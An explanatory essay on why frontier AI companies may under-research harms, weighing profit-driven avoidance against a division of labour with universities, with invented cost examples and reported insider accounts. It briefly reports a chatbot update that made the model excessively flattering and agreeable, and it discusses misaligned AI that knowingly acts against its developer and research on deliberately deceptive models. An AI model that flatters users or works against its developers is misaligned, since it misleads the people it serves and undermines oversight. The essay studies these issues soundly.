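# Safety and ethics questions that AI companies are said to leave understudied

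## How AI companies choose, fund and release research

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Besides building models to sell, they employ researchers who study whether the models are safe and how they affect users. Current and former staff and outside critics say the companies do little research on some questions, or publish little of it. They most often name harms from products already in use, job losses, environmental damage, the companies' own role in the AI race, and the concentration of power in these companies.

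There are two main explanations for why AI companies might leave some safety and ethics questions understudied. The avoidance explanation is that companies neglect or withhold research because its results could lose them money, damage their reputation or limit their freedom to act. The division-of-labour explanation is that companies leave some questions to universities, governments and nonprofits, which would have to give up less other work to study them. Both explanations are hard to test without knowing how research inside a company goes from a question to a published result, and at which stages it can stop.

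### The companies and their research

Sources differ on which companies they include when they discuss AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers those three plus Meta and Microsoft. A claim about what "AI companies" study may therefore rest on three firms or on five, and neither study covers xAI.

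The research falls into about six kinds, and Anthropic's *Research* page lists a team for most of them. Alignment research is meant to make models behave as people intend, and to understand the risks when they don't. Testing shows what a model can do, especially anything dangerous, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks. Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model to learn how it arrives at its answers. Societal impact research covers how people use AI and how it affects their thinking, work and relationships. Economic research measures the effects on workers, firms and whole economies. Policy research covers what governments might do about these risks and effects, and it informs what the company tells lawmakers.

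Other companies divide the work differently, and the divisions change over time. Anthropic has since combined its testing, societal impact and economics teams into the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. Many people in the field also use the term "responsible AI research" for research on the ethical, social and legal effects of AI, including bias and fairness. This research overlaps with several of the six kinds.

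The distinction between pre-deployment and deployment-stage research matters more for the dispute. Pre-deployment research examines a model before its release, for example to check whether it can write working malware. Deployment-stage research examines how AI products affect users and society once they are in use. For example, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that nearly 81,000 users of Claude, the company's chatbot, described how they use AI and what they fear from it.

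Some topics can be studied either before or after a model is released. A researcher interested in bias could run a thousand invented job applications through a model before its release, or could follow what happened to real applicants at an employer that uses it. The two studies could easily produce different results. Strauss and colleagues point out that a model's output varies with the prompt, the context and the software around it, and that a business that pays to use the model through a programming interface may run it without the safeguards in the developer's own app. The second study also needs usage data, the records of how people use a product and how it responds, which normally only the company holds.

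### Four points at which a question can drop out

Critics call a question "understudied" in four different situations. Take the question of whether heavy chatbot use makes lonely people lonelier. A company might never study it, assign too few people or too little computing power to answer it, keep the results internal, or publish them in a softened form. In the last two cases, the company has studied the question. Outsiders can't tell a study the company never started from one it never released, because neither leads to a published paper.

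Delaney and colleagues name three business incentives for companies to favour some safety research over the rest. A good reputation for safety attracts customers and skilled staff. Regulators may require certain work, such as research on explaining how a model reached a decision. And some safety research makes the product better. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. It began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful as well. The loneliness study has no obvious product benefit of that kind. Delaney and colleagues left the values of founders and staff out of their analysis because they could not tell how those values would affect particular research choices. Strauss and colleagues give beliefs more weight. They think worry about rare catastrophes,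 as well as commerce, has drawn researchers towards studying the model itself and away from studying its everyday use.

The best evidence that nobody at a company chose to study a question would be the company's list of projects and the proposals its managers rejected. Rejected proposals usually leave emails behind. If a question never occurred to anyone, there is no record of it, and outsiders have to infer the gap from the lack of staff, job adverts and papers on the subject.

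Companies also have to allocate people and computing power, or "compute". When established labs complain of being "compute constrained", they mean that they lack the data-centre capacity to do open-ended research, train their newest models and serve existing customers all at once (Fortune, 2026). Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats this as an economic problem, since compute used for safety research can't also serve customers or help build a stronger model. Gan draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it moves among these uses, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. By Gan's reading of the accounts, paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the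 first half of 2026, and the rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

How much of the research share goes to safety is harder to establish. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. It also groups all safety work together, so it can't show whether any particular question received too little.

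In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI much more capable than humans. The pledge did not cover compute acquired later. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of today's stock is only 2.5 percent of the stock three years later. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a database of everything a company runs on its chips, with the processor hours each job used and details such as the type of work and the model involved. They designed it to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same entries would show how much compute safety research gets.

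Compute records would still miss a good deal, because some research, such as an economist's study of layoffs, needs colleagues, survey money and usage data far more than chips. Staffing is a better sign of support for that work, but it is also easy to misread. Google has moved most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold papers to other work within a year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize, and nobody at Google had reason to fear its results. A company can also close a team while people elsewhere continue to study its questions. When OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in 2024, the team's economists went to the company's new chief economist, Fortune (2024) reported.

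Companies may then withhold finished results. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot. Researchers also told the newspaper that the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Fear of embarrassment might explain withholding the first kind of work, but it is a poor explanation for withholding the second.

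AI companies can also have legitimate reasons not to publish research. Delaney and colleagues list several: a paper on how to defend a model may teach attackers how to get past the defence, a safety technique that also improves the product may help competitors or foreign governments, and writing a paper takes work that busy people skip. A company's motive for withholding a study is therefore hard to judge without a witness or document that shows what the study contained and who decided to withhold it.

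A company might soften a paper's findings by reporting that the average user of its chatbot was no lonelier after a month, while omitting that the heaviest users were lonelier. Every sentence in the paper could be true, so an outsider would need an earlier draft, the underlying data or the word of somebody who worked on it to detect the omission.

Readers occasionally learn that a company has withheld information from a report. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, on terms that let Anthropic remove anything non-public from the report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to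 disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it did so, which companies rarely do in their own papers.

### The evidence and its weaknesses

Often only people who have worked at an AI company can describe a meeting where a manager stopped a paper, and much of what they say reaches the public anonymously. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a Wired report from December 2025 in which four unnamed people said that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic research team's scope. A reader can't tell which papers the four had in mind, or whether they saw the same events separately or heard about them from one another.

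Most named witnesses have left their companies, some of them in a dispute, and they may want to justify leaving or have a new employer with its own view. Tom Cunningham, one of the economists whose departure Wired linked to the dispute, now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This doesn't make such people wrong, and those who stay have salaries and shares at stake, which probably distorts the record at least as much in the other direction.

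People who speak under their own names don't always give details either. CNN (2026) reported that when the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote of having seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say why he was leaving. Anthropic thanked him for his work and added that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. Sharma's statement is so general that it fits almost any account of what goes on inside the company. Testimony is much more useful when it identifies a study, a date and a decision that others could confirm.

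Counting papers doesn't rely on anyone's memory. A researcher collects what a company has published over some period, sorts it by topic and compares the totals, and anyone can repeat the exercise. The main weakness is that the count misses unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues call this potentially a significant limitation of their own count, and added their analysis of incentives partly to make up for it. Counts can also leave out published work. Delaney and colleagues set out to study the safe development of models, so they excluded work on reducing the risks of systems already in use, and their count can't show whether companies neglect that work. Strauss and colleagues included it but excluded system cards, the reports that companies issue alongside new models and that often contain safety tests. A low count shows that the public has few papers of the kind counted, but not which of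 the four points is responsible.

Internal documents that come out in court are useful evidence because staff wrote them at the time, for colleagues, usually without expecting outsiders to read them. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand such documents from the other, but its lawyers then look for the ones that help their client. The plaintiffs file alarming emails, and the company files reassuring ones and asks the judge to seal others. The press may see only a single worried employee's memo, with no sign of how managers answered it.

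Lawsuits also cover some subjects much better than others, because somebody has to claim an injury. The cases that Strauss and colleagues describe concern copyright, false statements by chatbots in legal work, and teenagers whom a companion chatbot allegedly encouraged to harm themselves. Court papers about what a company knew of its effect on national employment are much less likely, so their absence means very little.

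The remaining source is what companies report about themselves, and for some facts it is the only one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests of models cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from within the companies. But the company picks what to measure and when to report it. Anthropic grades its own progress towards its charter in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), where its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

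Companies also write for different audiences. When Anthropic introduced *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to the public, it said that the world can't see what is going on inside AI labs. Its share filing, written for investors who can sue over misleading statements, has a different tone. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

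Official safety reports can also arrive late and contain little. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" and three weeks later published a six-page model card, a short document on a model's abilities and safety. According to Fortune (2025), British lawmakers complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had taken part. Google DeepMind defended its conduct. A card this short could mean that the company tested thoroughly but chose not to describe the work, or that it tested very little.

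## The argument that companies avoid research that could hurt them

The avoidance explanation can hold even if everyone at an AI company is honest, as long as the company pays for a study and is harmed by a bad result while most of the benefit goes to other people. If a company finds that heavy use of its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, it may lose customers, face lawsuits and attract regulators. Users, doctors and lawmakers gain from the finding without paying for it, as do rival companies, which learn about a likely fault in their own products. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will do less of this research than would be best for society, which economists call underprovision.

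### Why a company may prefer not to know

The numbers in this example are all invented. A study costs $1 million. The answer is worth $2 million to the company, perhaps because it can fix a feature before customers complain, and $50 million to everyone else. There is a 30 percent chance of a bad finding, and publishing one would cost the company $20 million in lost sales and legal bills.

If the company commits to publishing whatever it finds, its expected result in millions of dollars is 2 − 1 − (0.3 × 20) = −5. Society as a whole would still gain about $45 million after subtracting the company's loss. But the company can't collect any of the $50 million, so it turns the study down. It would agree to publish only if the chance of a bad finding were below 5 percent. If the avoidance explanation is right, then, companies will mostly publish studies they expected to turn out well.

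The company could also run the study and keep it secret, gaining $1 million if nothing leaks. Suppose that a hidden bad finding would cost $40 million if it came out, twice as much as a published one, because the company would also have to explain the concealment. If *p* is the chance that a bad finding comes out, the expected result in millions of dollars is 1 − (0.3 × 40 × *p*), or 1 − 12*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below one in twelve, or about 8 percent.

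| What the company does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Publishes whatever it finds | −$5 million |
| Keeps the study secret, 5 percent chance of exposure | +$0.4 million |
| Keeps the study secret, 20 percent chance of exposure | −$1.4 million |
| Does not run the study | $0 |

Once the company has a bad finding, publishing it costs $20 million for certain, while hiding it has an expected cost of $40 million times *p*, the chance of exposure. Hiding is therefore cheaper whenever *p* is below 50 percent. Between 8 and 50 percent, managers would hide a bad finding if they had one, but managers who think ahead would rather not have one. Dozens of people may see a study inside a company, and some of them will leave, so the chance of exposure could easily exceed 8 percent. Making leaks more likely can therefore lead a company to skip a study that it would otherwise have done in secret.

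The example assumes that nobody else would discover the harm. If discovery by outsiders would also cost the company $20 million, publishing becomes better than not looking once the chance of that discovery is above about 83 percent. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that outsiders would struggle to trace. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues more generally that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, or when they fall on third parties. One of its examples is fake intimate imagery, where the victim may never have used the product.

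*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a more mixed result. In its formal model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it provides. Frontier AI companies are mostly in the supplier's position, although many also sell their own apps.

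### The legal penalty for knowing

In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, given the dangers it knew about or should have known about. An internal study that finds a danger shows that the company knew, so a court may be more likely to find it negligent when something goes wrong. Delaney and colleagues raise this problem for research in which a company deliberately builds a model with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it. In many American states, a jury can also award extra damages if a company knew of a danger and disregarded it, which is one reason to expect a hidden finding to cost a company more than a published one.

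According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, companies and insurers trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. They hide the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so others don't learn how to prevent the next incident. The proposal cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and argues that there is no reason to expect AI to be different. Strauss and colleagues warn that sharing usage data could also expose AI companies to liability. They think outside researchers probably won't get good access without a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish disclosure made in good faith.

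Ignorance is not a complete defence, though, because a company can also be liable for dangers it "should have known" about. If every competitor tests whether its chatbot gives instructions for suicide, a company that skipped the test will look careless in court. This pressure works only where such a test is already normal. The first company to study a new question creates evidence against itself and may also raise the standard that courts expect of the whole industry. Liability could therefore encourage research on familiar dangers and discourage research on new ones.

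### Pressure from competitors and investors

Competition also discourages further testing, because a company that delays a release to do it may lose customers to a less careful rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many frontier AI companies probably see falling behind as a bigger threat to their survival than liability for rare disasters, partly because many are start-ups spending their money very fast. That no longer describes all of them. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its share filing, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion on hand.

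If companies give little thought to lawsuits over rare disasters, fear of being sued gives them little reason to avoid researching those disasters. That fear probably discourages research mainly on harms that many users already suffer, while competition is likely to hold back slow research with no deadline the most.

Competition can also leave safety questions unstudied even when no one fears the results. In spring 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later admitted that its release process had no specific test for this behaviour, even though it was researching users' emotional reliance on chatbots. In the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary of their own study, Strauss and colleagues blame the race for market share. They also quote Nathan Lambert, who considers the episode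 an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about useful answers than about keeping people hooked. Neither account suggests that OpenAI skipped the test because it feared the result.

Investors have reasons to want both safety disclosures and fast releases. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* tells investors to look for disclosures about serious safety incidents, but also to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Managers who expect investors to watch for these effects have a reason not to commission a study that might recommend a delay.

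### The argument applied to AI companies

Strauss and colleagues argue that economic incentives may keep AI companies from fully researching or publicising anything that could slow the adoption of their products or bring stricter regulation. As evidence, they point to a pattern in which a product harms people, companies change little or even loosen their rules, and research stays focused on models in the laboratory. For example, after the self-harm lawsuits against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, Meta allowed explicit romantic role-play with its own bots. Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware, but Strauss and colleagues saw no proportionate increase in its research on safeguards for products in use.

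These cases are good evidence that companies take commercial risks, but weaker evidence that they avoid research. The lawsuits were against Character.AI, not Meta, and Anthropic published the misuse report itself. Strauss and colleagues partly answer the point about Anthropic's report by saying that companies' disclosures focus almost entirely on malicious use and ignore equivalent harm from ordinary, profit-making use. Companies would do this if they were avoiding research that could hurt them, because a report about fraudsters embarrasses a company much less than one about a feature it designed and sells.

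### What insiders have said

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and then advised executives on the company's and the world's readiness for very capable AI. When he left in October 2024, after more than six years, he said one reason was the difficulty of publishing. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that the company had become so high-profile, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much."

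Brundage did not name a paper that OpenAI had blocked or say which topics were hardest to publish on. He also left because he wanted to be more independent and felt he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI, and he couldn't say which reason mattered most. He still encouraged most people to work there. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage said OpenAI's limits had grown "increasingly restrictive", which is stronger than what he wrote. OpenAI told Meyer that it was excited to learn from his independent work, and it had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. That offer is more consistent with a company that doesn't want its own name on the results than with one that wants to prevent the research altogether.

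Meyer also recalls an earlier dispute, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner did publish the paper, but less senior employees could reasonably have concluded that publishing a similar one might harm their careers.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported on publication review at Google DeepMind, drawing on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead in AI. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the new process mostly affected papers that might show flaws in Google's products or give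 away techniques worth money. DeepMind responded that it still intended to publish research, and that it was changing its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. Only the restrictions on work about product weaknesses clearly support the argument that companies avoid research that could hurt them, since any company might protect a valuable technique.

Contracts can also stop people from describing research that their company never published. In November 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain objected to a clause that bars them from criticising the company, even after they leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of it. One employee said that even an unenforceable clause would intimidate people. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say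 Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google agreed to drop the post-employment restrictions for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. In the invented example, such a clause makes a hidden finding less likely to come out, so secret research becomes safer for the company, which may then do more of it.

### What safety research can earn a company

Companies publish a lot of safety research, some of it unflattering, so they must benefit from it. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI systems, observes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to distinguish themselves from competitors. Safety also helps with hiring. The State of AI, a news site, describes a researcher named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He found the safety work there sincere, but hard to protect while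 competitors kept advancing.

A company that restricts research may also lose staff. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical workers. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. Staff also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, so the effect of the publication rules alone could be small.

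Delaney and colleagues assessed 11 kinds of technical safety research against three incentives for companies: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training models on human feedback does well on all three because it makes chatbots more helpful, less offensive and less likely to produce illegal content. Interpretability research matters little to most customers but attracts skilled engineers. Research on making models reliable in unfamiliar situations could open up markets such as surgery and driverless cars.

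Companies also benefit from safety tests, but mainly when their models pass. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may want to develop the tests themselves to influence what regulators later require, and that companies have an incentive to make the tests too easy. A company can therefore research a topic extensively and still avoid the questions whose answers could hurt it most.

Delaney and colleagues found three kinds of research that companies had published little on and probably would not gain much more reason to pursue. One was building deliberately misaligned models to study, which could alarm the public, encourage regulation and create legal risk. Another was the safety of many AI systems interacting, where it may be unclear who is to blame for a failure. The third was designing new kinds of AI that are safe from the start, which is slow and unlikely to improve current products.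 Companies sometimes did such research despite weak incentives. Anthropic's researchers pioneered the work on deliberately misaligned models despite its risks to the company, and the paper's count missed relevant work by DeepMind on interacting systems.

Their analysis covers only technical research, but the same three incentives also apply to the topics that critics say companies neglect. Companies have commercial reasons to study some harms from products in use and to avoid studying others. A chatbot that invents court cases annoys paying customers, so research on accuracy improves sales. A feature that makes some users dependent on the chatbot may also keep them subscribed, so research on it could cost the company money. Brundage similarly says that commercial incentives encourage some safety work, but he would not rely on them for risks that are ambiguous, new, spread across many people,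 or unlikely but very severe.

Companies have even less incentive to study job losses and environmental damage. An employer that buys AI to save on wages is unlikely to pay more because the supplier has studied layoffs, and people who live near a power station may not be customers. Research on a company's own power or its part in the AI race doesn't improve the product, and it might give governments reason to restrict the company. If the avoidance explanation is right, companies are likely to publish least on these topics, and what they do publish is likely to be mostly reassuring.

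## The argument that companies leave some questions to others better placed

According to the division-of-labour explanation, AI companies have limited research time, so they put their researchers on questions that outsiders would struggle with, such as how to train a new model to follow instructions. They leave the rest to others, including questions about job losses, energy use and the companies' own power. A company could therefore leave these questions unstudied without fearing what it might find.

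The fact that an AI company would do better work on a question than a university is not enough reason for the company to take it on. One objection, which may be true, is that companies would probably do better work on almost any question about AI, because they employ some of the best researchers in the field and hold the best data.

### Comparative advantage

In this invented example, a researcher at an AI company can finish either six alignment studies or three social studies (studies of how AI affects people) in a year. A university researcher can finish one alignment study or two social studies.

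| Researcher | Alignment studies a year | Social studies a year | Alignment studies given up per social study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| University, with usage data | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| University, without usage data | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The company researcher is better at both kinds of study. But she gives up two alignment studies for every social study she does, while the university researcher gives up only half of one. Economists would say that the university has a comparative advantage in social studies, because it gives up less alignment work to do them, and that the company has a comparative advantage in alignment studies.

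If each researcher splits the year evenly between the two subjects, together they finish 3.5 alignment studies and 2.5 social studies. Now suppose they specialise, so that the university researcher does only social studies and the company researcher spends just two months on them. They still finish 2.5 social studies, but they also finish five alignment studies, 1.5 more than before, without either working longer.

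The argument shows which division of work would produce the most research, but not that anyone will adopt it. A university researcher needs a salary and a reason to choose the subject. If she can't get a grant and writes about something else, the company's decision to concentrate on alignment leaves the social research undone. AI companies do fund some outside research, but the argument holds only if there is enough money to study the questions that the companies have dropped.

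The example also assumes that the company has a fixed number of researchers who can switch between subjects. But an engineer who works on alignment may not have the skills to study layoffs, and a company as rich as Anthropic could hire ten more economists without taking anyone off alignment. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the Anthropic Institute began with around 30 people and that its early hires included the economist Anton Korinek from the University of Virginia. An economist who makes that move gains access to the company's data but probably loses some freedom to publish. So the division-of-labour explanation works best for things that companies can't easily buy more of, such as computing power or the attention of a few senior people.

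### Who holds the data

Many questions about how chatbots affect people require usage data. Without it, the university researcher has to recruit volunteers or collect news reports of incidents, and she finishes only 0.4 social studies a year. She now gives up 2.5 alignment studies for each social study. The company still gives up two, so it gains the comparative advantage in social studies, even though nobody there has become any better at them.

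The company has the advantage only if the lack of data cuts the university's output by more than three-quarters, to below half a study a year. A loss that large seems plausible for research on what lonely people tell a chatbot. It is much less plausible for research on layoffs, because economists can use payroll records and employer surveys, which AI companies mostly don't have.

Strauss and colleagues describe a paradox in which the companies with the most complete data on deployed AI have the least incentive to study its harms publicly. A company may therefore have a comparative advantage in studying the questions it would least like to answer.

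Anthropic has claimed this advantage for itself. In its research agenda for the Institute, Anthropic (2026) repeats its earlier argument that good safety research requires close contact with frontier AI systems, and says the same is true of research on security, the economy and society. When Anthropic launched the Institute, it said the staff would have information that "only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". If Anthropic is right, a company can't leave these questions to outsiders and expect good answers unless it shares that information.

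The company also decides whether outsiders get the data. In the example, the two researchers could finish 2.5 social studies and five alignment studies when the university had access. Without access, the company researcher has to spend ten months of the year on social studies to reach the same 2.5, and the pair finish only two alignment studies instead of five. A company that wanted to concentrate on alignment would so have a good reason to share usage data, unless the burden of protecting users' privacy outweighed the benefit of sharing. If companies refuse data even when researchers could use it safely, the division-of-labour explanation looks much weaker.

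Access to the models may matter less than researchers assume. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger says many of his colleagues feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. But access varies within companies, and some employees told Transformer they had little more access than academics do.

Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be particularly well suited to interpretability research, because developing better techniques doesn't require the largest models and the work produces papers, which academics need for their careers. Yet interpretability made up about a quarter of the company safety papers they counted, and Anthropic wrote most of those. They think Anthropic's values and history may explain this. Companies therefore do some research that universities could also do, though Anthropic could still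 have a comparative advantage in interpretability.

Delaney and colleagues also expect companies to gain more than outsiders from AI that helps with safety research, because companies can use their models before release. Suppose that, in the example, AI doubles the company researcher's output to 12 alignment studies a year but leaves her at three social studies, because she still has to wait for people to change their jobs or habits. The company would then give up four alignment studies for each social study, and the university would regain the advantage even without usage data. Society would get more alignment research but would still wait two and a half years for each social study.

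### What Google DeepMind left out

Google DeepMind has set aside a whole area of risk partly because it thinks AI developers are badly placed to deal with it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plans for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as 99 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

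They consider four areas of risk. Misuse happens when a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, and misalignment when the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Mistakes happen when the AI does not know that its output will cause harm. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

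The paper by Shah and colleagues concentrates on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe ones unlikely. They leave out structural risks because each often needs its own approach, and because these risks are "much harder for an AI developer to address", as they often call for new norms or institutions. They add that deciding what would count as a solution may require a wider political discussion.

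Their examples of structural risks include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, growing inequality that strains democracies, and surveillance that helps dictatorships last. They also exclude race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster because its rivals might, on the grounds that this is a governance issue that needs wider involvement from society. The exclusions cover several topics that critics say companies neglect. One of the paper's authors, Allan Dafoe, had co-written an article on structural risks that the paper cites, so the exclusions were not an oversight.

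The paper's reason applies mainly to fixing structural risks, though, and a company can be very good at measuring a problem even if it is bad at fixing it. Shah and colleagues worry, for example, that people's values could become locked in if everyone relied on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions. A company can't design society's response to that on its own, but the company that runs the assistant is in the best position to find out how many people ask it for moral advice and whether they follow that advice.

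Shah and colleagues leave ways of tackling structural risks to future work, and don't say who should do that work. They say that better alignment techniques will at least help people put solutions into practice. For example, a government could require models to follow rules that are hard to define precisely, if developers knew how to train models to do so.

The exclusion also applies only to one paper. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the post that introduced the paper, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) mention other work at Google DeepMind on harmful content, bias and transparency. They also say that two nonprofits, Apollo and Redwood Research, advised the company on its safety framework. But both advised on misalignment, which DeepMind was already studying, so this is not an example of the company helping outsiders take on the questions it had left out.

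Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, made remarks to the podcast host Robert Wiblin that better support the division of labour. He said his team's main difficulty was now getting obviously useful measures into place inside a complicated organisation, rather than finding the ideal approach. Adding a safety feature to Gemini, Google's main AI model, means working around hundreds of constraints that affect one another. No university researcher can do that job. If it is now the most valuable safety work, a company has a good reason to keep the people who can do it away from other projects.

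### Studies that nobody would believe

Outsiders may also be better placed because readers would not trust the company's answer. If OpenAI concluded in a study that it did not have too much power, few people would change their minds, however careful the work was.

Readers' trust can change the comparison as much as access to data does. Suppose a company researcher could finish three studies a year of her employer's power, but readers believed only one in ten. She would produce 0.3 believable studies a year and give up 20 alignment studies for each. A university researcher without inside data might finish only 0.4 a year, but if readers believed her, she would give up only 2.5 alignment studies for each. The university would then have the advantage on this subject, even though the company knows far more.

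If a company studied its own influence over a government and reported no problem, readers would mostly doubt the result. They would probably believe it if it admitted to having too much influence, because it would have had a strong reason to hide this. So the company can expect little credit for a reassuring result and a lot of trouble from a worrying one. The avoidance explanation and the division-of-labour explanation both predict that it will skip the study. Telling them apart would require checking whether the company helps someone else do the research, for instance by showing an outside researcher its government contracts and lobbying records.

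Delaney and colleagues discuss a similar problem with safety tests, which companies may be tempted to make too easy. They think research on testing by other organisations would be valuable, regardless of how much the companies do or fund. A company could pay outsiders to design the tests, as it pays accountants for an audit, but outsiders who want repeat business may also make them too easy. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest that governments and philanthropists support the work. The same probably applies to research on a company's power, since a grant from that company could make readers doubt a university's findings.

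### Ranking catastrophes first

The people who choose a company's research may believe that preventing catastrophes matters most. In that case, they would leave the same questions unstudied even if no outsider were available to study them and the answers could not hurt the company.

Strauss and colleagues describe this motive critically as an ideology of "x-risk", or existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. They say that alignment research and model testing grew out of a philosophy centred on unlikely but potentially catastrophic events, with the model itself seen as the source of danger. According to them, it draws on ideas such as Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward or punishment should decide how a person acts. In their view, the philosophy spread through the companies and eventually into universities, which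 would make outsiders less likely to fill the gaps.

Shah and colleagues, who hold these priorities, give a different reason for them. They argue that society can handle most risks from a new technology by releasing it in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. This does not work for severe harms, meaning those big enough to significantly harm humanity, because nobody can wait to see one happen before deciding how to prevent it. They compare the situation to the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule that out by calculation. They also think AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, which would leave little time to prepare. They say other risks are important too, but severe ones need a radically different approach.

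Shah and colleagues concentrate on dangers where they can foresee how AI would acquire the necessary abilities, and defer the new risks that superintelligence (AI far beyond human intelligence) might bring. Their reasoning is therefore not quite Pascal's Wager, since someone who let the largest imaginable stakes decide everything would start with superintelligence.

Ranking catastrophes first still depends on numbers that nobody can measure. Suppose that a year of research on chatbots and suicide would prevent 500 deaths, while another team could spend the year lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would kall all eight billion people. Lowering that chance by one in ten million would save 800 lives on average, so the second team's work would come first, but lowering it by one in a hundred million would save only 80. Two people who care equally about every life could easily disagree about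 which figure is closer to the truth, and a company could sincerely settle on the one that suits its business.

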